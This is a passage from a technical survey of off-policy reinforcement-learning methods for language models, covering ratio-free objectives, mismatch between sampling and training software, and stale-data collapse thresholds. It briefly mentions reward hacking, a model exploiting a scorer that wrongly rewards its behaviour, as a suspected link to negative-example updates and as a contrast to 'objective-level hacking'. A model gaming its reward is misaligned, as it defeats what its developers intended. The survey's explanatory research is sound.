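| VESPO | The rollout's weight, at about 1.24 | Changes every weight except those near 1 | Widely spread weights leave few rollouts that count |
| P3O | Each token's weight, at the batch's effective share | Token-level bias, truncation and a pull towards the old policy | Collapsed when the recorded probabilities ignored the sampling temperature |

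## Training without importance weights

Some methods leave the gradient unweighted, or nearly so, instead of limiting the importance weights. They train on old rollouts as they are, with an objective that still makes sense when a different policy generated the answers.

### REINFORCE without assumptions about the data

Yao and colleagues derive group-relative REINFORCE, which uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, without assuming anything about where the answers came from.

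They start with a goal for a single step: maximise the expected reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_t$. The best policy for this goal multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Any two answers to the same prompt then satisfy

$$r_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)}=r_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.5 and two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the odds of the first against the second should rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. This holds for every such pair, regardless of where the answers came from.

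The next step is to square the difference between the two sides and add up the squares over all pairs in the group. At the start of the step $\pi$ equals $\pi_t$, so the logarithms are zero and only the rewards remain. One gradient step to reduce the sum therefore moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. This is the group-relative REINFORCE update.

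The derivation does not guarantee that training reaches the best policy. The sum of squares has the right minimum only if there are unlimited answers covering everything the model could write, and the algorithm takes just one step towards that minimum before starting again from the new policy. The KL penalty also resets at each step, so nothing limits the total distance the policy travels. In the earlier example with three actions, this update ended up at the second-best action. Yao and colleagues conclude that training on old data also needs regularisation, to keep the policy from moving too far, and data weighting, to change which answers influence it.

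They think PPO's clipping acts as regularisation and its ratio weights are unnecessary. To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school maths with stale data. GRPO performed almost the same when they removed the weights but still used the ratios to decide which tokens to clip. Without clipping, REINFORCE collapsed. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up training and kept it stable, except when all the data came from the initial model.

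Other methods regularise differently. AsymRE, from Meta, subtracts a baseline slightly below the group mean, which is the same as adding a small reward for imitating every old answer, good or bad. Yao and colleagues tried weighting the data by dropping some low-reward answers and, separately, by giving high-reward answers more weight. The second approach earned higher rewards than GRPO on a larger set of maths problems, at a similar KL divergence from the initial model.

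### What ratio-free objectives converge to

OAPL, which Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, introduced, measures the KL penalty from the behaviour policy $\mu$ instead of the current one. The policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)}=r(y)-V^*,\qquad V^*=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

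The soft value $V^*$ is close to the mean reward when $\beta$ is large and close to the highest reward when $\beta$ is small. Since it is an average over $\mu$, a group of old answers is enough to estimate it. OAPL then fits the policy by least squares:

$$\min_\pi\sum_i\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}-(r_i-\hat V)\Big)^2$$

Each answer's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its advantage minus $\beta\log(\pi/\mu)$, so it shrinks as the policy approaches its target. The old probabilities $\mu$ appear inside the logarithm instead of in a ratio that multiplies the gradient.

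Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, show that this loss usually leads to a different policy from $\pi^*$. Let $A$ be the advantage and $\rho=\pi/\mu$ the ratio for a whole answer. Minimising the average loss, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, gives

$$\log\rho+\kappa\rho=\frac{A}{\beta}$$

where the constant $\kappa$ enforces the sum. When $\kappa$ is zero, $\rho=e^{A/\beta}$, which is the intended target. A positive $\kappa$ holds back the answers with the largest advantages, so that their ratios grow roughly in proportion to the advantage instead of exponentially. Sakhi and colleagues call this target pessimistic, because the policy relies less on a few high rewards in a small sample. A negative $\kappa$ amplifies the largest advantages and makes the target very sensitive to small errors.

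The baseline determines the sign of $\kappa$ and affects where training ends. Suppose the old policy solved a problem half the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. With the soft value as the baseline, the target policy solves it 88% of the time. This falls to 83% with the mean reward as the baseline, and to 73% with the mean minus $\beta$.

Estimating the soft value from a small group makes $\kappa$ negative on average. Ritter and colleagues avoided this in practice by using two values of $\beta$, 1 for the baseline and 0.001 for the loss. If two of eight answers are correct, the baseline is 0.36 with $\beta=1$ but 0.999 with $\beta=0.001$. A baseline of 0.999 would leave the correct answers with almost no advantage, so nearly all of the update would push down wrong answers.

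Sakhi and colleagues propose the mean minus $\beta$ instead. They tested it on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with lags of 32, 128 and 256 updates. Their version remained stable at all three lags, while OAPL became unstable as the lag grew. At a lag of 32, OAPL also collapsed when $\beta$ was small. However, they ran OAPL with a single $\beta$, as in its theory, so the comparison gives little evidence about the version Ritter and colleagues used, which has two $\beta$ values.

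### Why negative examples are dangerous

Training can raise the log-probability of a good answer only to 0, where its probability is 1, but it can lower the log-probability of a bad answer without limit.

Without importance weights, training on old data keeps pushing down a bad answer even after the policy has almost stopped writing it. Suppose the answer made up 30% of the old data, but the current policy writes it only 1% of the time. Each sample pushes the answer's logit down with a strength of about 1, so the average push is 0.3 on old data and 0.01 on fresh data. When the answer's probability has fallen to 0.01%, the average push on fresh data is only 0.0001, but on old data it is still 0.3. These updates change parameters that the model also uses to produce every other answer. The probability taken from bad answers has to move to other answers, which is one reason to suspect a link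 with reward hacking.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that early stopping, a lower baseline and a KL penalty towards the old policy all reduce the danger by partly ignoring negative examples. With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline of −1 removes them entirely. Their own method, TOPR, keeps the full weight on positive examples and reduces the weight of a negative one as the current policy becomes less likely to write it. Here $W$ is again the importance weight of the whole answer:

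| Method | Weight of a positive example | Weight of a negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating positive examples only | 1 | 0 |
| Uncorrected REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| Exact importance weighting | $W$ | $W$ |
| Truncation at 1 | $\min(W,1)$ | $\min(W,1)$ |
| TOPR | 1 | $\min(W,1)$ |

TOPR gives a weight of 0.01 to a bad answer that has become 100 times rarer, so training pushes the answer down less as its probability falls, just as it would on fresh data. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this gives the objective an upper bound, and that any fixed minimum weight above zero on negative examples would remove that bound. A good answer that has become 100 times rarer keeps a weight of 1, instead of the 0.01 that truncation would give it, so the model can relearn it quickly.

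### Experiments with TOPR

Le Roux and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grade-school maths. The initial model wrote 16 answers to each of 7,473 problems, and they trained on these answers for one pass without generating new ones. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs did not state an answer in the required form. PPO soon stopped improving because most of the data had left its clipping range. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, did better than both, but TOPR reached the highest accuracy. Training on the correct answers alone was stable but clearly less accurate than TOPR. On the harder MATH problems, TOPR almost doubled the initial model's accuracy.

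Exact importance weighting did as well as TOPR under the standard settings, which included a gradient limit of 1. Le Roux and colleagues then raised the limit to 100 and used data with 60% wrong answers. TOPR still improved on the initial model, but with exact weighting the share of bad reasoning rose from 12% before training to 31%. Truncating the weights at 1 reached a slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR but did worse when correct answers were scarce.

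TOPR worked best when positive examples made up about 10–20% of the total weight. If half of the answers are correct, reaching 20% requires a baseline of 0.6. AsymRE and Sakhi and colleagues instead lower the baseline, which gives positive examples more weight. The taper probably explains the difference, since negative examples are worth keeping once they can no longer destabilise training.

The answers in these experiments had at most 512 tokens. In the earlier log-normal example with 10,000 tokens, the median $W$ was 0.007, so TOPR would give most negative examples almost no weight. Training would then be close to imitating only the correct answers, a method that did worse in the TOPR paper's tests.

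### Reasoning models trained on very old data

Ritter and colleagues tested OAPL on much longer answers, with up to 16,384 tokens. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on maths problems and copied its weights to the sampler every 50 updates. At each copy they also discarded the stored data, so every batch came from a single behaviour policy and was at most about 50 updates old. The comparison run used GRPO with importance weights and data at most one update old.

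OAPL scored higher than GRPO on all three competition benchmarks, AIME, HMMT and BRUMO 2025. Its single answers were more accurate, and at least one of five or ten answers was more likely to be correct. Ritter and colleagues plot these scores but give no exact figures. Each score is the highest accuracy during training, averaged over three runs, which favours the method whose accuracy fluctuates more. They also tuned OAPL's two values of $\beta$, while GRPO used the standard clipping range of 0.2. GRPO's answers became much more uniform, while OAPL's stayed varied. OAPL also learned stably when they copied the weights only every 100 updates.

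The programming experiment used even older data. A 14-billion-parameter model generated eight solutions to each problem, trained on them for about 400 updates, then generated a second set and trained on that. On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, it matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model that started from the same base and trained with a variant of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 solutions and DeepCoder about 650,000, although some of DeepCoder's were shorter. Ritter and colleagues used the benchmark itself to choose the best of four checkpoints, and they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%. The result supports the claim that data this old can be useful, but it does not isolate the effect of removing importance weights.

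Databricks later used OAPL to train a larger search agent, described in *KARL* (2026). Training stayed stable with at most three rounds of data generation, without using importance weights or discarding stale data. Several of OAPL's developers work at Databricks, so this result is not independent confirmation.

An outside comparison of AsymRE with GRPO gave mixed results. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), the two were both trained on stale data, and AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven maths benchmarks while GRPO averaged 46.4%. AsymRE led by 9 points on MATH-500, but GRPO was ahead on AMC and on both years of AIME.

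### When the different target matters

The main objection to these methods is that they no longer maximise expected reward. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, make this precise by asking which updates leave the best policy unchanged once training reaches it. Without a KL penalty, an update on old data leaves that policy unchanged only if it weights whole rollouts in proportion to $W$. With a penalty, a baseline equal to the soft value also works. At the penalised optimum, every answer has the same reward after subtracting its penalty, so all advantages are zero whichever policy generated the data.

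This property justifies ratio-free training as a way to find the penalised optimum, which is not generally the policy with the highest expected reward. It is weaker than having an unbiased gradient, because the update can still point in a different direction from the true gradient before training reaches the optimum.

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the two goals are almost the same. With a small $\beta$, the penalised optimum puts nearly all its probability on correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the old policy, so its expected reward is close to the maximum. Most of the experiments above used tasks of this kind, so they barely test the objection.

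When rewards are graded, the penalised optimum may not choose the highest-reward action most often. In the earlier example with three actions, the old policy chose the best action, with reward 1, 5% of the time and the second-best, with reward 0.8, 55% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the penalised optimum chooses the best action 11% of the time and the second-best 78%. It chooses the best action more often than the second-best only if $\beta$ is below about 0.08, and such a small $\beta$ also makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the rewards.

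Collecting new data from the updated policy reduces the difference. If each round reaches its target and the new policy then generates the next batch, the odds of the best action against the second-best rise by a factor of about 1.5 per round. After about six rounds, the two are equally likely, and further rounds favour the best action. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves a related result for a single choice among fixed actions with positive rewards. In that setting, training on the model's own reward-weighted samples converges to the best action, and somewhat old samples can speed this up. The objection therefore matters most when rewards are graded, good answers are rare in the old data and the trainer seldom or never collects a new batch.

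## Mismatch between sampling and training software

Most systems generate text with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two programs compute slightly different token probabilities even with the same weights. This engine mismatch makes data off-policy even when the trainer uses every rollout immediately and only once, and copying the weights to the sampler more often does not help.

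### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model training, can represent only the even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Processors usually add in a more precise format and round at the end, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

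The order depends on the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor. Sampling and training software use different kernels, partly because sampling software writes text token by token, while training software processes a finished text all at once. Even a single kernel may divide its work differently when the batch size changes, so a token's probability can depend on how many other prompts the processor is handling. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, which began an answer with "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The sampler always chose its most probable token. With the same weights and the same text, the training software gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break in place of the word "that". The two programs nearly agreed at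 most other positions.

Some developers widen the gap by sampling in FP8, a faster 8-bit format, while training in BF16. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that in mixture-of-experts models, this mismatch grows with model size. A tiny rounding difference can send a token through different experts, the specialised parts of these networks. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that the two programs gave to tokens. In a dense model, the differences were small and bounded, as expected from rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were just as small, but a few were far larger, especially where the programs had chosen different experts at many layers.

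The engine ratio $k_t=\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)/\mu(y_t)$ is the part of a token's importance ratio that comes from engine mismatch, with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ again standing for the old weights in the training software. Let $p$ be the token's probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and let $d$ be its odds under $\pi_{\text{old}}$ divided by its odds under $\mu$. Yu and colleagues show that

$$k_t=p+(1-p)\,d$$

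If the odds differ by a factor of 2, the engine ratio is 1.9 for a token with $p=0.1$ but only 1.01 for one with $p=0.99$. The measured spread of $d$ hardly depended on the model's confidence. Uncertain tokens therefore have more extreme ratios, even though the two programs' odds differ about as much for them as for other tokens.

### The collapses of 2025

Yao, Liu and colleagues reported the problem in August 2025. When they ran a dense Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters in vLLM and FSDP, some tokens had a probability of 1 in one program and 0 in the other. To correct for this, they applied truncated importance sampling to each token's ratio. In the later workshop version, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, this correction improved ordinary BF16 training, and runs that sampled in 8 bits did as well as runs that sampled in BF16.

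A month later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) published their investigation of the collapses at ByteDance. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO in four runs, using 1,024 rollouts per step. Each run learnt steadily for a while, then the gradient norm exploded and the reward collapsed. Some runs made four updates per batch and others made only one. The single-update runs failed too, although their samples were not stale, and the standard fixes did not help, so Liu and colleagues began to examine the software instead of the algorithm.

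*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) objects that engine mismatch does not explain why GRPO often collapses while PPO stays comparatively stable on the same kind of task. Both algorithms learn from samples generated by a separate program, so the objection suggests that mismatch alone is not enough to cause collapse and that something in GRPO makes it more vulnerable. Researchers needed a run without mismatch to find out whether it can cause a collapse at all.

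### A baseline without mismatch

The Zero-Mismatch study built a baseline with no mismatch between sampler and trainer. Its sampler, VeXact, shares its model code with the FSDP trainer and uses kernels whose results do not depend on the batch size, so the two programs give bitwise identical probabilities. The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, which rules out staleness, and the runs differed only in the sampler.

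With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact. These results are the strongest evidence that mismatch alone can ruin an otherwise successful run.

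The next experiments used GRPO with four updates per batch, which needs each token's old probability as the denominator of its ratio. A trainer can use the probability the sampler recorded or recompute it with the training software, which leaves out the engine ratio. In a run on the dense model with recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and was near zero after step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and did not reach zero. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93. Further runs with other random seeds, another dataset and a small Llama model gave the same ranking.

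Monitoring could have missed the first of these failures. The estimated KL divergence between the updated policy and the recomputed old policy stayed flat for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Both policies run on the training software, so the estimate does not measure their distance from the sampler.

The failure with recorded probabilities is harder to explain, because the ratio computed from them includes the mismatch. The study's explanation is that the gradient improves the policy as the training software computes it, and some of that improvement does not carry over to the sampler. In a ten-step test, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising, since tokens share the model's weights and an update on one can move another the wrong way. Such a short test is only weak evidence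 for this explanation.

One combination of corrections closely tracked the mismatch-free baseline. It caps each token's engine ratio, then drops any rollout whose total mismatch exceeds a threshold. Computing that total from the engine ratio worked better than using the full importance ratio, which also counts policy movement that PPO's clipping already limits. The close match to the baseline comes from one dense model on maths problems. Other developers have no mismatch-free run to compare with, so they would have to choose the thresholds largely by guesswork.

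### Why a fix for staleness may not fix mismatch

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested each source of off-policy data separately. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, with a sampler that either ran in FP8 with the latest weights or ran in BF16 but kept its initial weights throughout. The table gives accuracy on held-out puzzles, averaged over three runs. The model scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% after on-policy training.

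| Correction | FP8 sampler, latest weights | BF16 sampler, initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Token ratios capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centring, introduced by Marek and Ryabinin in 2026, subtracts the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ at each prefix. This average is zero only on fresh data. In the earlier two-action example, score centring gives an average update of 0.25 with any baseline, which has the right sign but is still biased. Li and colleagues argue that the remaining bias stays small when it comes from a fixed numerical difference but grows when it comes from old weights, because each biased update moves the policy further from the sampler. Their runs were short and their models small, but the ranking of the corrections clearly depends on the source of the mismatch.

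### Weighting and masking

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, the Qwen team trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in BF16 on FP8 samples, with one update per batch. Weighting each token by its engine ratio, capped at 5, gave the most stable training. Without this correction, training quickly collapsed and the model's outputs became much less varied.

Uncapped ratios are risky even for single tokens. Yu and colleagues calculated that, on a trained mixture-of-experts model, exact token weighting would make their upper limit on the gradient's error more than twenty times as large as with no weighting, because of a few extreme disagreements. They therefore cap $d$ instead of $k_t$. A cap of 2 on $d$ limits the weight to 1.9 for a token with $p=0.1$ and to 1.01 for one with $p=0.99$. A cap of 2 on $k_t$ would affect the second token only if its odds differed by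 more than a factor of 101. Their method had the highest average score on five maths benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they trained. The cap needs a minimum width, because for very confident tokens it otherwise becomes narrower than the rounding error of the stored probabilities. Without this minimum, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

Masking is the other option. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted their geometric-mean rule for dropping rollouts. Weighting and masking both act after the sampler has written the text, and neither removes the mismatch between the sampling and training programs.

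### Making the programs agree

FP16 also uses 16 bits, but it has three more bits than BF16 for the digits of a number and three fewer for its range. It rounds eight times as finely, so the sum in the example above comes to 258 in either order. In 2025, Qi and colleagues proposed using FP16 for both sampling and training. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) accepts that this can alleviate collapse but argues that it neglects the real goal, which is for the policy to perform well in the inference software that serves users. A more precise format helps with that goal only if the developer also deploys the model in it.

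A lower-precision number format can also reduce the mismatch if both programs use it. LMSYS ran sampling and training in FP8 and reports that this removed the mismatch due to the number format and made training faster and more stable. Differences between kernels remain, so a shared format does not guarantee equal probabilities.

For mixture-of-experts models, the trainer can reuse an earlier choice of experts. Vanilla routing replay reuses the experts that the training software selected with the old weights, which reduces the effect of weight updates on routing. Rollout routing replay reuses the experts selected during sampling, which also reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training software. Both methods train a slightly different model from the one that will run later, because the reused experts may differ from those the model's router would select.

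The Qwen team found that this bias matters. With one update per batch, rollout routing replay reduced the divergence between the programs but did not improve the results, and training still collapsed without the engine-ratio weights. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and some form of replay to stay stable. Vanilla replay did better with two updates, and rollout replay did better with four or eight. Earlier work had found that rollout replay also helped on-policy. The Qwen team suggests that those runs, of at most 180 steps, were too short and that sampling in BF16 was a milder test.

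Sampling and training programs that produce bitwise-identical results, such as VeXact and its trainer, eliminate the mismatch. But they rely on kernels with a fixed order of operations, which are slower because they cannot divide the work in the fastest way for each batch. Identical results also do not prevent staleness, so an asynchronous system still needs to correct for samples generated with old weights.

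### Lowering the learning rate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Precision* that changing the number format did not prevent collapse in earlier work or in their own test. They trained four- and eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on about 13,000 maths problems. In the smaller model, mismatch rose and accuracy collapsed at about the same time, around step 300. Of the importance-weight corrections they tried, only truncated token ratios prevented the collapse, and most of the others led to a more complete collapse than using no correction. Reducing the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch low. A purely numerical artefact should not depend on the size of the updates, so they concluded that training itself moves the weights to regions where the mismatch between the two programs is larger.

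A low learning rate from the start would waste the early, stable part of training, so the schedule lowers the rate only after a sudden rise in the average answer length, which went from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. The rise is a warning because the upper bound on the gradient bias grows with the square of the length. The schedule's period is 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs, and the learning rate halves after each period, down to a minimum of a tenth of its initial value. On the four-billion-parameter model, the first halving came at step 204. Both models then trained stably and reached higher peak accuracy than at a constant rate. The factor of 1.8 was chosen empirically on these same models, and a task whose answers do not suddenly lengthen would give no signal.

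### Objective-level hacking

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, propose a mechanism by which mismatch could feed on itself. Suppose the training software gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the sampler gives it 0.03. The token turns up one and a half times as often as the trainer assumes, which has the same effect on average as giving it a weight of 1.5. Let $X_t(\theta)$ be a token's contribution to the objective, its ratio to the old policy times its advantage. An average over the sampler's tokens is then approximately an average over $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with each token weighted by $1/k_t$. Since $1/k_t$ averages 1, the objective that the trainer actually maximises is

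$$J'(\theta)\approx J(\theta)+\sum_t \mathrm{Cov}\Big(X_t(\theta),\,\frac{1}{k_t}\Big)$$

The covariance is an unintended second goal. Training can increase it by favouring tokens that the sampler overproduces when their advantage is positive and suppressing them when it is negative. Dong and colleagues call pursuing such a goal objective-level hacking. They argue that it pushes the model's parameters towards regions with more mismatch, which distorts the token weights further. Clipping can have a similar effect because it gives some tokens a weight of zero.

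Objective-level hacking is different from reward hacking, despite the similar name. In reward hacking, the model finds behaviour that the scoring procedure wrongly rewards, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward does not. Objective-level hacking comes from errors in how much weight the trainer gives each token. It can happen even when the verifier grades every answer correctly, and it doesn't require a falsely high score. In the collapsed vLLM run in the Zero-Mismatch study, for example, the training reward fell along with the benchmark score.

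### How well the experiments support the feedback loop

Dong and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model on maths problems, with four updates per batch, and measured mismatch as the standard deviation of the engine ratio over all tokens. Truncated importance sampling, which corrects the weights without making the sampling and training programs agree, markedly slowed the growth of the mismatch but did not stop it. The slowing is consistent with distorted weights from the sampler driving the mismatch, but because growth continued, they are at most part of the cause.

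With an upper clipping limit of 1.2, mismatch grew faster than with 1.28, although early in training the two limits clipped only 0.24% and 0.15% of tokens, respectively. GSPO clipped about 15%, but its mismatch did not grow in this way. This fits the theory, because GSPO clips whole answers and so does not single out rare tokens within them, but GSPO and GRPO also differ in other ways.

The best evidence comes from experiments that distorted the weights on purpose. Starting from a stable GSPO run, Dong and colleagues multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. Mismatch grew in each case, faster with larger factors, and the model's performance deteriorated. Mismatch also grew when they set these weights to zero. It did not grow with random weights that had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which suggests that the bias in the weights matters,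 not their variance. These experiments show that distorted weights can cause mismatch in this model. But even the smallest distortion was 20%, while the standard deviation of the real engine ratios in a comparable GRPO run was between 1.4% and 2.7%. It is therefore uncertain whether natural distortions are large enough to sustain the loop.

The formula does not establish the direction either. Within one update, $k_t$ is fixed, so increasing the covariance changes the policy but not the mismatch in the formula. Li and colleagues show that at a given prefix, the part of the update from the average advantage moves the trainer towards the sampler when that average is positive and away from it when it is negative. The sampler then receives the new weights and changes too. For the mismatch to grow, the new weights must also make the two programs round or route differently, and only the experiments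 provide evidence about that step.

As further evidence, Dong and colleagues report that returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the order of the data does not prevent collapse. A loop would explain this, but so would any persistent fault in the set-up.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Over the same number of updates, mismatch rose by 88% in the mixture-of-experts model but by only 2% in a dense seven-billion-parameter model, which was trained on different data. This may explain why Li and colleagues found the numerical difference approximately constant in dense models over 40 steps, and why their feedback loop involves old weights instead. Zhang and colleagues' learning-rate experiments, also on dense models, showed mismatch rising, but over hundreds of steps and close to a collapse. These results support Dong and colleagues' claim that updates can increase mismatch,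 but don't show that distorted token weights are the reason. Dong and colleagues' loop is therefore a plausible explanation of collapse in mixture-of-experts models, but there is good evidence for only one of its links and little for the loop as a whole.

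## How much staleness training tolerates

Developers can rarely remove engine mismatch completely, but they can choose how old their training data may get. The experiments described so far used lags of one to about 400 updates. How much a given lag matters also depends on the learning rate.

### Lag multiplied by learning rate

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the lag and the learning rate together. Their sampler copied the trainer's weights every $S$ updates, so its lag rose from 0 just after a copy to $S-1$ just before the next. They call $S$ the synchronisation interval. The learning rate $\eta$, which scales each update, stayed constant during a run. They trained two Llama 3.2 models, with one and three billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, using plain GRPO with one update per batch and no correction for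 staleness except the usual clip.

The table gives the update at which the training reward collapsed. Both models had the same results.

| $S$ | $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $\eta=5\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=2\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs stayed stable when the product $S\eta$ was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. The runs that collapsed all did so when the learning rates of their updates added up to $3.2\times10^{-5}$, regardless of $S$.

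With $S=16$ and $\eta=2\times10^{-7}$, the product $S\eta$ is $3.2\times10^{-6}$, so the run is unstable. It collapses after $3.2\times10^{-5}/(2\times10^{-7})=160$ updates, during which the weights are copied ten times. Halving either $S$ or $\eta$ makes training stable. Doubling $S$ to 32 leaves the collapse at update 160. At that interval, halving the learning rate is no longer enough, because the product is still $3.2\times10^{-6}$ and the collapse only moves to update 320. A developer who stopped that run at update 300 would have judged the setting safe.

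To test whether even lower rates prevent the collapse or only postpone it, Song and colleagues trained the larger Llama model at $S=32$ with four rates between $5\times10^{-8}$ and $8\times10^{-8}$. None of these runs collapsed in about 1,400 updates, more than twice as long as a collapsing run would last at the same rates. For this model, the threshold therefore lies between $2.56\times10^{-6}$ and $3.2\times10^{-6}$.

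They also trained Qwen3-8B on a different set of maths problems with $S=16$. Training was stable at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ and collapsed at the three higher rates, but only after a cumulative learning rate of $6.4\times10^{-5}$, twice the Llama figure. The time to collapse therefore has to be measured separately for each model and dataset.

### Why the product matters

The gradient bias from stale data depends on how far the weights have moved since the sampler last copied them. AdamW, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so the learning rate largely determines how far one update moves the model. If the current lag is $k$ and no update moves the weights by more than $U\eta$, then

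$$\|\text{bias}\|\;\le\;C\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-k}\|\;\le\;C\,U\,k\,\eta$$

Here $C$ measures how quickly the average gradient changes as the sampler's weights move away from the trainer's. The bound grows with each update and returns to zero each time the sampler copies the trainer's weights. Its maximum is $CU(S-1)\eta$, which is roughly proportional to $S\eta$.

The bound limits the size of the bias but not its direction, and some biases are harmless or even helpful. GRPO, for example, divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Suppose the sampler's old policy solves a hard problem 10% of the time and the current policy solves it 20%. In a large group, the standard deviation is 0.3 under the old policy and 0.4 under the current one. The stale update is then a third too large and pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved. On an easy problem,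 where the success rate has risen from 80% to 90%, the stale update is a quarter too small and slows the movement, as clipping also does.

Song and colleagues suggest that runs collapse when the reinforcing effects dominate. Each cycle then pushes the model in the same direction, and because AdamW limits the step size, the model moves a nearly constant distance per unit of learning rate. Eventually it leaves the region where the old data still give a useful gradient, which would explain why runs collapse at a fixed cumulative learning rate. Below the threshold, the movements mostly cancel. This explanation fits the collapse times, but they did not measure the direction of the bias or the distance the model moved.

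Most settings in the sweep were run with only one random seed, although three seeds at $S=32$ gave identical collapse times for the larger Llama model. The timing is also coarse, because Song and colleagues date a collapse by the first copy of the weights that scores badly. At $S=32$ and the highest learning rate, the first copy had already failed, so the collapse could have happened at any point in the first 32 updates. The experiments covered only small models and plain GRPO, and training with a stronger correction might tolerate a much larger product.

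### Learning from data 256 updates old

In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested much older data. They stored each rollout for at least 256 updates before training on it once, using six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. GRPO with its usual clip remained stable but lost accuracy. Without the clip, training at first went much better, sometimes as well as with fresh data, but then collapsed. They conclude that old rollouts can be as informative as fresh ones and that the clip discards much of that information.

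The clip removes more tokens when the data are older. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it removed 1.22% of tokens from stale data and 0.05% from fresh data. Even a share this small may matter, because the model tended to be uncertain about the tokens with the most extreme ratios. Frequently clipped tokens included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which often begin a new step in a solution.

Their replacement for the clip, M2PO (Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization), limits the mean squared logarithm of the token ratios:

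$$M_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log\rho_i)^2\le 0.04$$

While $M_2$ is above its limit, M2PO keeps dropping the token with the largest squared log-ratio. Like PPO's clip, it drops only tokens whose ratios have already moved in the direction of the update. Squaring keeps positive and negative log-ratios from cancelling, which can happen when a trainer estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens.

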